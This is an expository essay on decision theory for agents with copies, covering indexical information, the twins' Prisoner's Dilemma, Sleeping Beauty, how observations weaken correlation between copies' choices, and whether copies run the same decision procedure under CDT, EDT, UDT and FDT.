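# Indexical information and correlated decisions: when copies of an agent should act as one

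## What are copies, indexical information and correlated decisions?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcomes. Its textbook problems mostly involve one agent who knows who and where it is. A smaller literature, which goes back to Robert Nozick's work in the late 1960s, is about agents that have copies. Each copy knows that the others face the same choice and think about it in the same way. The main questions are whether a copy should treat its own decision as a guide to what the others will do, and whether it should still do so after learning something that sets it apart from them.

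### Two rooms

Suppose a machine scans an agent overnight and builds an atom-for-atom duplicate. In the morning, the two wake in separate but identical rooms, each with a left button and a right button on a table. Suppose also that the agent's thinking is deterministic, so the same memories and sights always lead to the same choice. Then if one copy presses left, the other does too. No signal passes between them. Their choices match because they run the same procedure on the same input.

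In a variant of this case, someone paints a 1 on the wall of one room and a 2 on the wall of the other before the copies wake, and both copies know this in advance. A copy that wakes and reads "1" learns which copy it is, but nothing new about what the world contains, because it already knew that there were two rooms with those numbers and a copy of itself in each.

That is *indexical information*, meaning information about which copy one is, or where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, makes the same distinction between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about one's place in it. A *self-locating belief* is a degree of belief about one's place. Before looking at the wall, each copy would presumably give probability 1/2 to being in room 1. After looking, one copy gives it probability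 1 and the other gives it probability 0.

The agent can also base its action on the number. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every possible observation. With blank walls there is only one possible observation, so the agent has two deterministic policies, "press left" and "press right". With numbered walls it has four. It can always press left, always press right, or press left for one number and right for the other, which it can do in two ways.

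*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "copy". An *exact copy* has the same decision procedure and the same observations as the agent. A *decision-theoretic copy* would act as the agent does in every relevant situation, though its observations may differ. The copies in the blank rooms are exact copies. Once they read the numbers, they are only decision-theoretic copies. The copy in room 2 would have done whatever the copy in room 1 did if it had woken there instead.

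### The twins' dilemma

Exact copies cause trouble for the argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which otherwise looks airtight. In this game, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect, and each wants only the best result for itself. Cooper and colleagues use the payoffs below in a more elaborate story where one of two twins wakes twice to face the choice. Each cell gives the agent's payoff and then its twin's.

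| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding the other copies' choices fixed. If the agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 3q + 2. Defecting is therefore worth 2 more whatever q is. Nothing the agent does can cause q to change, so an agent following CDT defects. The twin reasons identically, so both defect and get 2 each.

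Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that it performs that act, taking into account what the act reveals about other copies' choices. If the twins are sure to match, the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0 are ruled out. The payoff is then 3 if the agent cooperates and 2 if it defects, so an EDT agent cooperates. If a match is likely but not certain, the choice depends on the payoffs and on the *dependence* between the copies' choices, which is the probability that the other copy does X given that the agent does, minus the probability that the other copy does X given that the agent does not.

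*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that this disagreement is the same as the older one over Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. CDT recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled, while EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

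Lewis rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner takes the place of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because one good way to predict what somebody will do is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch. Lewis allowed the replica to be flesh and blood, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, provided it matches the original in the respects that bear on the decision. He credits the case where the other prisoner is a near-perfect replica to Nozick, who had already described a dilemma between twins.

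Lewis would defect, even against a twin he was certain would match him. He agreed with EDT that prisoners who leave the thousand can justifiably expect to get their million. But he argued that taking the thousand doesn't affect whether a prisoner gets the million, so each prisoner who takes it is a thousand better off than he would have been otherwise. For exact, deterministic copies, the problem is that "otherwise" describes a situation that cannot occur. The agent compares its payoff with what it would have got by cooperating *while its twin defected*, but exact copies in matching rooms never choose differently. A defender of CDT can answer that every choice involves imagining acts one won't perform. The two sides therefore disagree about what to hold fixed while imagining those acts, which a payoff table doesn't specify.

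Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, which reprints a magazine column from June 1983, argued for cooperation between players who are not duplicates. He thought it was enough that they reason well. Two children in different counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. Similarly, if reason dictates an answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it dictates the same answer to every rational player, so either all cooperate or all defect. Hofstadter called players *superrational* when they reason this way and take into account that the others are doing so too.

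He also tried it out on twenty friends, who all read the same letter and each played one round against all the others at once. (His payoffs differed slightly, with 1 rather than 2 for mutual defection.) Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The cooperators whose reasons he reports had not used his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Superrationality concerns players who all see the argument and know that the others see it, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result is a reason not to assume that minds that are merely similar will make the same choice.

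### Choosing for all the copies at once

The twins' dilemma is much easier to resolve if we ask what the agent, before being copied, would want both copies to do. The agent is then choosing a *joint policy*, meaning one policy carried out by all the copies and judged by its total effect. If each copy independently cooperates with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)², which simplifies to 2 + p. This is highest when p = 1, so the agent would want both copies to cooperate for certain. Cooperation is therefore the *ex ante optimal policy*, the one with the highest expected utility as judged before any copy learns which one it is.

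The two theories can disagree even here, because "before" is ambiguous. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a predictor bases its forecast on a person's DNA at birth, CDT will recommend taking both boxes from any vantage point after the birth. They therefore judge a policy as EDT does, by what the agent should expect given that it has that policy. From here on, "ex ante optimal" means optimal by this standard.

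*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) turns the evening-before question into a general rule. The agent chooses by its prior beliefs, the ones it started with, rather than by beliefs it has updated on what it sees. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes this idea for an artificial agent with a decision algorithm called S. S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. For each possible Y, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X wherever this computation occurs, and it picks the Y whose consequences it likes best overall. An ordinary Bayesian would first rule out every possible world that conflicts with X. Dai's algorithm skips that step. If a world never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on the answer in some other way, then that world is the same whatever Y is and doesn't affect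 the comparison.

Twins in blank rooms receive the same input X, so a single answer fixes what both copies do, and cooperating is the better answer. If the rooms have different numbers painted on the walls, there are two inputs to consider. Dai's original version, now known as UDT1, picks an action for the input it has received, while a later version, UDT1.1, picks a whole policy. The difference matters when the copies need to do different things.

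Copies sometimes need to act differently, so saying that they "act as a single decision procedure" can mislead. The phrase can mean that they perform the same act or that they follow the same policy. Suppose two copies are each told to write down the number on the wall, and one sees a 1 while the other sees a 2. They write different numbers, but they follow the same policy.

Chance can make their acts differ, just as a number can. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to the one who sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. Superrational players are sure to lose if they all do the same thing. But they can all adopt the same *rule*, which is to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if one particular face comes up. Then exactly one telegram arrives a little more than a third of the time, and each player has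 a chance of just under 2% of winning the billion.

People objected to Hofstadter that a player who rolls "don't send" has no hope of the prize and might as well send the telegram. He answered that someone who overrides the die never really decided to follow it. That is true, but it won't persuade a player who sees no reason to stand by the earlier decision once the die has landed.

### Sleeping Beauty

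So far the number of copies has been fixed. When it depends on how the world turns out, a copy's beliefs about itself are linked to its beliefs about everything else. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, whose best-known statement is Elga's. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) uses the following version. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. She never remembers an earlier waking, and she can't tell from the room what day it is. She knows all of this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

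After tails, Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves are related in the same way as the agents in the blank rooms, although no machine duplicates her. The two selves follow the same procedure and have the same observations, and only the date differs.

*Halfers* answer 1/2, because Beauty was going to wake up at least once however the coin landed, so waking up gives her no evidence about it. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experiment were run many times, only about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. More generally, thirding gives a world more weight the more copies in it share one's observations, and halfing does not. Thirding calculates the probability of each waking by dividing the expected number of times it occurs by the expected total number of wakings. Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails each have an expected count of 1/2, out of a total of 3/2,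 so each gets a probability of 1/3. Halfing gives 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings.

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, thinks that both camps are wrong and proposes a hybrid. The two standard rules and their numbers are still enough to follow what copies do.

### What changes when copies can tell themselves apart

Cases with identical agents are easier to solve. Armstrong found that a few principles are enough to decide the variants of Sleeping Beauty and many similar problems, once the decision is fully specified. This approach fails when the agents are not identical, and he developed Anthropic Decision Theory to try to extend it to them. Anything that distinguishes the copies, such as a number on a wall, can change three separate things, so the difficulty has more than one source.

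Indexical information can affect whether copies make the same choice, but sometimes it has no bearing on the choice. Conitzer describes a Beauty who may wake in a white room or a black one, with everything about her situation, including the bets on offer, symmetrical between the colours. If she accepts a bet in the white room, that is strong evidence that she would accept it in the black room too, since it is hard to see why she would treat them differently. But suppose copies in numbered rooms each have to pick one of two equally good envelopes, marked 1 and 2. The number on the wall is an obvious way to break the tie, so copies in different rooms may well pick different envelopes.

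Indexical information can also change what each copy believes about the world. The room numbers didn't do this in the two-rooms case, but learning the day can do it in Beauty's. Suppose someone tells her on waking that it is Monday. This is clearly indexical information, yet it rules out one of the two tails wakings and doesn't rule out the heads waking. A thirder's confidence in heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A halfer who updates in the usual way goes from 1/2 to 2/3, though some, known as double-halfers, hold that it should stay at 1/2. So a Beauty who knows it is Monday can disagree about the coin toss with a Beauty who doesn't, without either making a mistake.

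The remaining question is whether selfish interests coincide. An agent has *indexical values* if its preferences refer to itself, for instance if it cares only about what this particular copy receives. Suppose a plan takes $10 from the copy in room 1 and gives $30 to the copy in room 2. Before they read their room numbers, two selfish copies agree about the plan. Each has an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $30, so the plan is worth $10 to each on average. Once they read the numbers, the copy in room 1 no longer wants the plan. It has learned which room it is in, but nothing new about the world, and it may still reason exactly as its double does. If the copies cared about their combined money instead, the plan would be worth $20 to both of them, before and after they read the numbers.

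## How do different observations weaken the link between copies' choices?

Copies of an agent that see different numbers on a wall can choose differently even if they think in the same way. We can model the agent as Dai's S, a function from inputs to acts. If S is deterministic, two copies that both receive the input x will both perform S(x).

Copies with equal inputs therefore act alike, and copies who know this can rule out some outcomes. Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game where two players each pick option 1 or option 2. They get 2 each if they pick differently, 1 each if both pick option 2, and nothing if both pick option 1. Ordinary players might hope to get 2 each, but perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe, can be certain that they will pick alike and so can rule out that payoff.

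If the numbers are painted on the walls of otherwise identical rooms, the copies receive different inputs, which we can call 1 and 2. Their acts are then S(1) and S(2). S is like a table with one row for each possible input. Determinism fixes what each row contains, but it doesn't require any two rows to agree. The twins' dilemma has two inputs and two acts, so there are four possible policies.

| Policy | Act in room 1 | Act in room 2 | Equal credence | Mostly ignores the number |
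|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Cooperate only in room 1 | cooperate | defect | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Cooperate only in room 2 | defect | cooperate | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Always defect | defect | defect | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The probabilities are a copy's own degrees of belief. S may be deterministic, but a copy that hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know what S returns for its own input, let alone for the other input.

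In the column of equal credences, two policies remain possible if the copy in room 1 cooperates. The other copy cooperates under one of them, so the probability that it cooperates is 1/2. That probability is also 1/2 if the copy in room 1 defects, so the two acts are independent even though both copies run the same function.

The dependence between the copies' choices, written Δ, measures this:

Δ = P(the other does X | I do X) − P(the other does X | I do not do X)

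With only two acts available, Δ is the same whichever one is X. Exact copies have Δ = 1, and equal credence in the four policies gives Δ = 0. Δ can also be negative. Suppose an agent knows only that, in a tie, either both copies will take the envelope with their own room's number on it or both will take the other one. The copies will take different envelopes either way, so Δ = −1.

An agent will usually suspect that S ignores the number. Suppose that with probability q, S does ignore it and returns the same act in both rooms. With probability 1 − q, the number affects the output unpredictably and the two acts are independent. Let a be the probability of cooperating, and assume it is the same in both cases. If the agent cooperates, the other copy cooperates with probability q + (1 − q)a. If the agent defects, the other copy cooperates with probability (1 − q)a. The difference is Δ = q. The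 last column of the table uses this model with q = 0.8 and a = 1/2.

Copies can match often even when Δ is zero. Suppose each copy is 99% likely to defect and their acts are independent. They will match about 98% of the time, but Δ is zero because each is 99% likely to defect whatever the other does. If instead each copy is initially equally likely to cooperate or defect, and the copies match with probability m, then Δ = 2m − 1.

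### How much dependence does cooperation need?

CDT ignores Δ altogether and defects in the twins' dilemma. For EDT, everything turns on it. Let r be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and s the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects, so Δ = r − s. With the payoffs from the earlier table, cooperating is worth 3r. Defecting is worth 5s + 2(1 − s), which is 2 + 3s. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 3r − 3s − 2, or

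3Δ − 2.

An EDT agent cooperates only if this is positive, that is, if Δ is greater than 2/3. Defecting always earns the agent 2 more, and the twin's cooperation is worth 3 to it, so an agent that cooperates gives up a certain 2 in exchange for an increase of Δ in its chance of getting 3. If both acts start out equally likely, the copies have to match more than five times in six for the agent to cooperate.

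The formula is this simple only because defecting gains the same 2 against a cooperator as against a defector. Under Hofstadter's payoffs, which give 1 instead of 2 for mutual defection, the two gains differ, so r and s matter separately. If both acts are equally likely at the outset, the threshold falls to 3/7.

Larger stakes can make the Δ required for EDT to favor cooperation much smaller. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, place the two far apart, and feed both exactly the same simulated inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Sending the million is better by 1,000,000Δ − 1,000 dollars, so EDT recommends it whenever Δ is above one in a thousand.

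For Carlsmith's perfect twins Δ is 1, and he thinks defecting is "totally crazy". Whatever one twin writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's, which he calls a kind of control over the distant copy. A twin offered ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards differ would fail however hard it tried.

### Counting the differences

Most copies will not stay in identical simulated rooms. Suppose two copies leave the scanner, lead separate lives, and form different memories. How strongly will their choices still be linked when they later face the dilemma?

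Suppose each difference between the copies' histories has a 0.99 probability of leaving the match intact, and otherwise makes their acts independent. After n differences, the match is still intact with probability 0.99ⁿ, so Δ = 0.99ⁿ. After 40 differences, Δ is about 0.669, just above the threshold of 2/3. After 41, it is about 0.662, and an EDT agent defects. With Carlsmith's payoffs of a million and a thousand, the agent would keep cooperating until the 688th difference.

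This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the 0.99 and the result is very sensitive to it. At 0.9 per difference, cooperation ends at the 4th difference, and at 0.999 it ends at the 406th. The calculation also assumes that every difference is equally likely to break the match, that no later difference repairs it, and that a break makes the copies' acts independent. If each break reversed the other copy's act instead, Δ would be 0.98ⁿ and cooperation would end at the 21st difference.

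The weakest assumption is that the differences are independent. A procedure that ignores the colour of the walls will probably ignore the colour of the carpet too. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that S ignores all trivial differences when it faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Then Δ stays at 0.99 or above after a thousand of them. Their number hardly matters, because the agent's only real doubt is whether S responds to trivial differences at all.

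### Why a small difference can matter more than a large one

Carlsmith also considers twins that are not perfect copies. The copying may introduce small errors, the surroundings may vary randomly, or one twin may have a blue hat and the other a red one. Any of these differences might stop the whiteboard trick from working, but he still thinks it very plausible that the twins' choices of button will stay strongly correlated, and that the agent should take this into account if so. He thinks the same applies even when the authorities have changed the copy's values, so that one twin wants flourishing utopias and the other wants paperclips, provided the correlation is strong enough and mutual cooperation is valuable enough.

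Matching on the whiteboard requires much more similarity than matching on the button. Matching drawings require something close to two instances of a whole mind, since any stray association might change a line. *Notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, points out that cooperation needs only a second instance of the agent's decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". Creatures that make the same choice in one limited problem should therefore be much easier to find than creatures that would doodle the same thing.

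Even a large difference in what two copies see and hear may not weaken the link between their choices. A copy in a rainforest and a copy in an office will still agree about a sum, as Hofstadter's two children did, because the calculation doesn't depend on their surroundings.

Information about the payoffs is different, because S is supposed to respond to it. Suppose a notice in room 2 announces a fine of 10 for defecting there. The copy in room 2 will now cooperate to avoid the fine, whatever it thinks about twins and correlation. If the copy in room 1 knows about the notice, it can be nearly certain of this before it chooses, so its own act gives it almost no further evidence about what the other copy will do. Δ falls close to zero, and EDT recommends defecting in room 1, even though the two are still decision-theoretic copies.

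Even a small difference in observations can weaken the link when the choice is almost a tie. Suppose S adds up the considerations for and against cooperating, and cooperates if the total is above zero. An observation that shifts the total by 0.1 won't change the act if the total is 5, but could reverse it if the total is 0.05. The two equally good envelopes are the extreme case. Whether an observation can change the act depends on how far it shifts the total compared with how far the total is from zero, and the size of the sensory difference is a poor guide to either.

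In the twins' dilemma, an EDT agent is nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Δ is close to 2/3. Cooperating is better by 0.7 when Δ is 0.9, but by only 0.01 when Δ is 0.67. The agent needs the most precise estimate of Δ near 2/3, but the dependence is also least robust there, because a slight difference in how two copies estimate Δ could lead one to cooperate and the other to defect. An agent that expects this should lower its estimate of Δ, which makes cooperation look even worse.

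Carlsmith's own example of a difference that might matter is a light that signals to one twin that the other has already chosen. Visually, this is no bigger a change than a hat. But some people who see the light start thinking that the other's choice is settled and that they might as well defect, because the light bears on an argument they were already half inclined to accept. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether cooperating after seeing the light is still evidence that the other twin cooperated without seeing it.

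Carlsmith also asks what would happen if the twins practised with play money. With nothing at stake, they might choose by counting the letters in a made-up sentence, or by spinning round with their eyes shut and pressing the first button they saw. Even minor differences between them would make their choices diverge quickly. This divergence wouldn't show much about the real case, where the incentives rule out most of these whims. Carlsmith says that if the twins match only when the money is real, they should still cooperate when it is.

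### White rooms and black rooms

An agent may have to estimate q knowing only that the copies see different colours. Conitzer claims that choices in white rooms are evidence about choices in black ones. His Dutch book against EDT, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, depends on this claim. An evidential decision theorist could escape the Dutch book by refusing to let a choice in one room affect her beliefs about any room she could tell apart from it, but Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable.

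He compares it to watching Kim be kind to someone who happens to be standing on her left. We become more confident that Kim would be kind to other people on her left. It would be absurd not to become more confident about people on her right as well, unless we knew of a relevant asymmetry, such as poor hearing in her right ear that frustrated her greatly.

As the comparison shows, giving the four policies equal credence commits the agent to learning nothing about what S does on one input from seeing what S does on another, however alike the inputs are. Equal credence is therefore not a neutral way to represent knowing nothing about S. When we judge other people's characters, we use what they do in one situation to predict what they will do in similar ones. An agent that expects any regularity in its own behaviour should likewise put extra weight on the policies that treat similar rooms alike,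 which means a positive q in the mixture model.

Conitzer then supposes that Beauty has had a neurological examination. In one version, it shows that entirely separate parts of her brain make the decisions in white rooms and in black rooms. He concedes that she could perhaps argue, in that case, that one choice tells her nothing about the other. In another version, it shows that room colour has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions. Treating the two choices as unrelated then seems entirely unreasonable. His argument needs only one set of details under which the choices are linked, so an opponent can't answer it by pointing to the version with separate brain parts.

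He is right to say "perhaps" about the separated brain, because separate machinery doesn't guarantee independent answers. Hofstadter's two children have no neurons in common, yet they get the same answer. If the two parts of Beauty's brain learned to reason from the same lessons, one part's choice would still be some evidence about the other's. Conversely, the examination that finds no influence of colour gives Δ = 1 only if nothing else differs between the two wakings.

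Conitzer's argument doesn't require certainty either. He notes that it still works if a choice in the white room makes Beauty only 99% confident that she chooses the same way in the black room, leaving 1% for the chance that colour somehow matters. If she has that confidence whichever way she chooses, Δ is 0.98, well above what the twins' dilemma requires.

### What if the copy already knows its own inclination?

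In the comparison with Kim, we are onlookers. We learn about her character from what she does because we didn't know it beforehand, but Kim may have known it all along. A copy deciding whether to cooperate could also already know its own character, which is the idea behind the *tickle defence* of EDT.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses Newcomb's problem to show how an observation can weaken such a link. Suppose an agent feels a tickle in its left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the opaque box, and never otherwise. Once the agent has noticed whether the tickle is there, it knows whether the million is there, and its choice of boxes gives it no further evidence. The tickle *screens off* the million from the act, meaning that the probability of the million given the tickle is the same whether or not we also condition on the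 act. An EDT agent then takes both boxes, just as a CDT agent does.

Real predictors don't cause tickles. But Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argued that EDT, properly applied, gives the same recommendations as CDT in general, because a reflective agent has a substitute. A common cause of the prediction and the act can influence a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows its beliefs and desires, it already has all the evidence that its act could give it. Huttegger calls this knowledge a *metatickle*.

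The same argument applies to copies. Suppose two copies share a leaning, which is equally likely to be towards cooperating or defecting, and each independently follows it 95% of the time. If a copy doesn't know its leaning, the probability that the other cooperates is 90.5% given that it cooperates itself and 9.5% given that it defects. The difference, Δ, is 0.81, and EDT recommends cooperating. If the copy instead notices by introspection that it leans towards cooperating, the other will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever this one does, so Δ is zero and defecting is worth 2 more than cooperating. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, describes Eells's defence as having this effect in the twins' dilemma, where an agent aware of its own beliefs, desires and deliberation can apply EDT and still defect.

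It is odd for an agent to defect because it has noticed that it leans towards cooperating, since noticing that it is about to defect gives it new evidence about its leaning. Any serious version of the defence therefore has to include how the agent's evidence changes as it deliberates.

Huttegger describes a model by Brian Skyrms that does this for Newcomb's problem. The agent assigns a probability to each act and shifts probability towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. The dependence between act and prediction is strongest while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain what it will do. In the twins' dilemma, let p be the agent's probability of defecting and suppose, for illustration, that Δ = 4p(1 − p). An undecided agent has a Δ of 1, so it moves towards cooperating. As it becomes surer that it will cooperate, Δ falls. When p reaches about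 0.21, Δ is 2/3 and the two acts have equal value. If p drops any lower, defecting looks better and p rises again, so the agent settles at this point, inclined to cooperate but never certain. Only an agent that starts more than about 79% likely to defect ends up certain to defect.

Huttegger thinks Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too early. In his own model, the agent keeps learning about its own attitudes even when the two acts have equal value, and the dependence keeps shrinking whether or not the agent has made up its mind. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but it eventually settles on taking both. In the twin case, it would defect. This rescues the defence only for agents who know themselves well enough that their choice gives no further evidence about the prediction or the twin's choice, and Huttegger accepts that this condition sometimes fails. An agent may believe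 that a predictor knows more than it does about how it decides.

Lewis made a similar objection. He granted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. A partly rational agent may not know how strong its beliefs and desires are until it acts, or something besides them may influence its choices. Huttegger answers that it is fair to compare decision theories by what they recommend to an agent fully capable of following them. That is reasonable for comparing CDT with EDT, but it is less helpful to an actual copy that wants to know its own Δ, which depends on how much the copy has learned about itself.

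Bas van Fraassen raised a different difficulty, which Armendt discusses. Suppose each prisoner might slip, choosing to defect but ending up cooperating, or the reverse, and the twins' slips are highly correlated. A prisoner who knows its own beliefs and desires still doesn't know whether it will slip. In the extreme case, both are known to choose defection and they slip only together. Then if one ends up cooperating, so does the other, and Δ between their acts is 1 again.

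In a passage Armendt quotes from *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) replied that an agent should regard the direction of any slip as random. They added that standards of rational decision don't apply to an agent that believes something will force its act to agree with the other's however it deliberates. Armendt agrees about that extreme, but points out that correlated slips can fall far short of making an act inevitable. Deliberation still has a point in those cases, and EDT still recommends what he considers the wrong act.

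How much this matters depends on what the copies have in common. Exact copies in a deterministic world make even the same slips. Copies with different surroundings probably don't, since a draught or a distracting noise can cause a slip of the hand. This makes van Fraassen's case harder to arrange for them.

The tickle defence also fails for exact copies for a simpler reason. Both acts are S(x), so if one copy cooperates the other does too, whatever the agent has learned about its leanings. Δ therefore remains 1 unless the agent already knows for certain what it will do. In the mixture model with numbered rooms, learning about a leaning changes a, the probability of cooperating, but Δ is still q, because the two rooms get the same answer whenever S ignores the number. Self-knowledge brings Δ down to zero only in the model where the copies share a leaning and each follows it or departs from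 it separately. A copy in room 1 that knows its own leaning therefore still needs to know whether the copy in room 2 is carrying out the same calculation or a separate one that tends the same way.

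## Is there a fact about whether two copies run the same decision procedure?

So far, we have treated S as one procedure and whatever differs between the copies as input to it. Dai did the same when he put all the agent's memories into X, along with what it currently sees. But suppose two copies leave the scanner and spend a year apart. We could say that they still run the same program on different memories, or that their experiences have changed the program, so there are now two.

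It isn't obvious where to look for the boundary between a decision procedure and the information it uses. People store memories by changing the neural connections they also think with, and ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. The number on the wall is an observation while a copy reads it, but becomes a memory a moment later.

### One procedure with two inputs, or two procedures

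Computability theory makes the problem exact. Suppose a program f takes two inputs, a history h and an observation o. By the *s-m-n theorem*, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved, there is a mechanical way to turn f and any particular history h into a new program that takes only the observation and always gives the same result:

f_h(o) = f(h, o)

The simplest way to do this is to write the history into the program as a constant. (The m and n in the theorem's name count the inputs we fix and the inputs we leave open.)

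Suppose that during the year apart a stranger either helped or cheated each copy, and that the copies now face a Prisoner's Dilemma with low or high stakes. The program f returns these acts:

| History | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | cooperate | cooperate |
| Cheated | defect | cooperate |

A stranger helped copy A and cheated copy B, and both copies now see that the stakes are high. If we treat each copy's history as an input, A and B run one procedure, f, on the inputs (helped, high) and (cheated, high). If we instead treat the history as part of the procedure, A runs f_helped, which always cooperates, and B runs f_cheated, which cooperates only when the stakes are high. These procedures differ because they return different acts when the stakes are low, although here both receive the same input, "high". The copies' behavior can't show which description is right, because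 both descriptions predict the same act in every case.

The choice of description matters because an agent that chooses a policy needs to know whose policy it is choosing. Suppose the high-stakes column is still blank and A is deciding how to fill it in, using the payoffs of the twins' dilemma. If A is choosing f, it fills in both entries. Cooperating in both gives each copy 3, defecting in both gives each 2, and one of each gives an average of 2.5, so A writes "cooperate" twice. If A is choosing only f_helped, B's entry belongs to another program. If A holds that entry fixed, defecting earns it 2 more whatever B does. In that case A should defect, even though both descriptions of the machine are correct.

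It is also unclear whether A and B are decision-theoretic copies. They would act alike in every situation if a "situation" includes what the stranger did, but not if it includes only the stakes.

Running the same program is also too easy a test to pass. A universal program U takes any program p and an observation as inputs, and runs p on that observation. Any two computable agents, however different, therefore run the same program U on different inputs. So the fact that two agents run the same program is not by itself a reason to expect them to act alike.

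One natural rule separates program from input at the moment of copying, so that whatever was scanned is the program and whatever came later is input. This fits the question of what the agent would have wanted before being copied, but it gives several answers for copies of copies and none for agents with no common ancestor. Another rule counts as input only what the agent hasn't yet processed, so two copies stop sharing a procedure once they have processed their room numbers. Computability theory doesn't favour either rule. Choosing between them partly means deciding how far back an agent should go when it asks what plan it would have endorsed.

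### Which function is the agent choosing?

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) requires an answer to whether two copies run the same decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed the theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Several physical systems may compute that function. An FDT agent in the twins' dilemma cooperates because it reasons that its twin is following the same reasoning, so they will either both cooperate or both defect.

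Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. The calculators will almost certainly show the same answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that both *subjunctively depend* on the function they compute. This doesn't require a shared history, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way. If someone had bought a green one in Paris instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

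This distinction is supposed to separate FDT from EDT. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares give this formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

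P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. The "do" operation sets a variable to a and updates only the variables downstream of it in G. CDT applies the same operation to the physical act.

The variable's name includes its inputs, so copies in rooms 1 and 2 set different variables, FDT(P, G, 1) and FDT(P, G, 2). Setting one changes the other only if G links them. The formula also has the boundary problem, because it doesn't specify whether a memory belongs to x or to P. This matters because an FDT agent doesn't update its probabilities on x. A memory in x changes which variable the agent sets, while a memory in P has already changed its probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, so one choice covers both rooms, but the copies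 still need to share P and G.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to work out the dependencies in G from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also say that a full specification of FDT will require a theory of "algorithmic similarity".

It is hard to say how much two programs must have in common to count as the same decision procedure. Requiring the same program text would be too strict, since two programs in different languages can carry out the same calculation. Requiring only the same outputs would be too lax. An agent that thinks hard about every dilemma and always ends up cooperating matches, on every input, the output of a machine built to press "cooperate" regardless, but the machine would still have cooperated if the agent had concluded that it should defect.

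The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of them applies directly to numbered rooms. Suppose FDT in fact returns B for one problem and B′ for another. When we imagine it returning A for the first problem, may we still assume that it returns B′ for the second? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. If the two problems are the dilemma as seen from room 1 and from room 2, Schwarz's question is whether the copies' choices are linked, and knowing that they share a function doesn't answer it.

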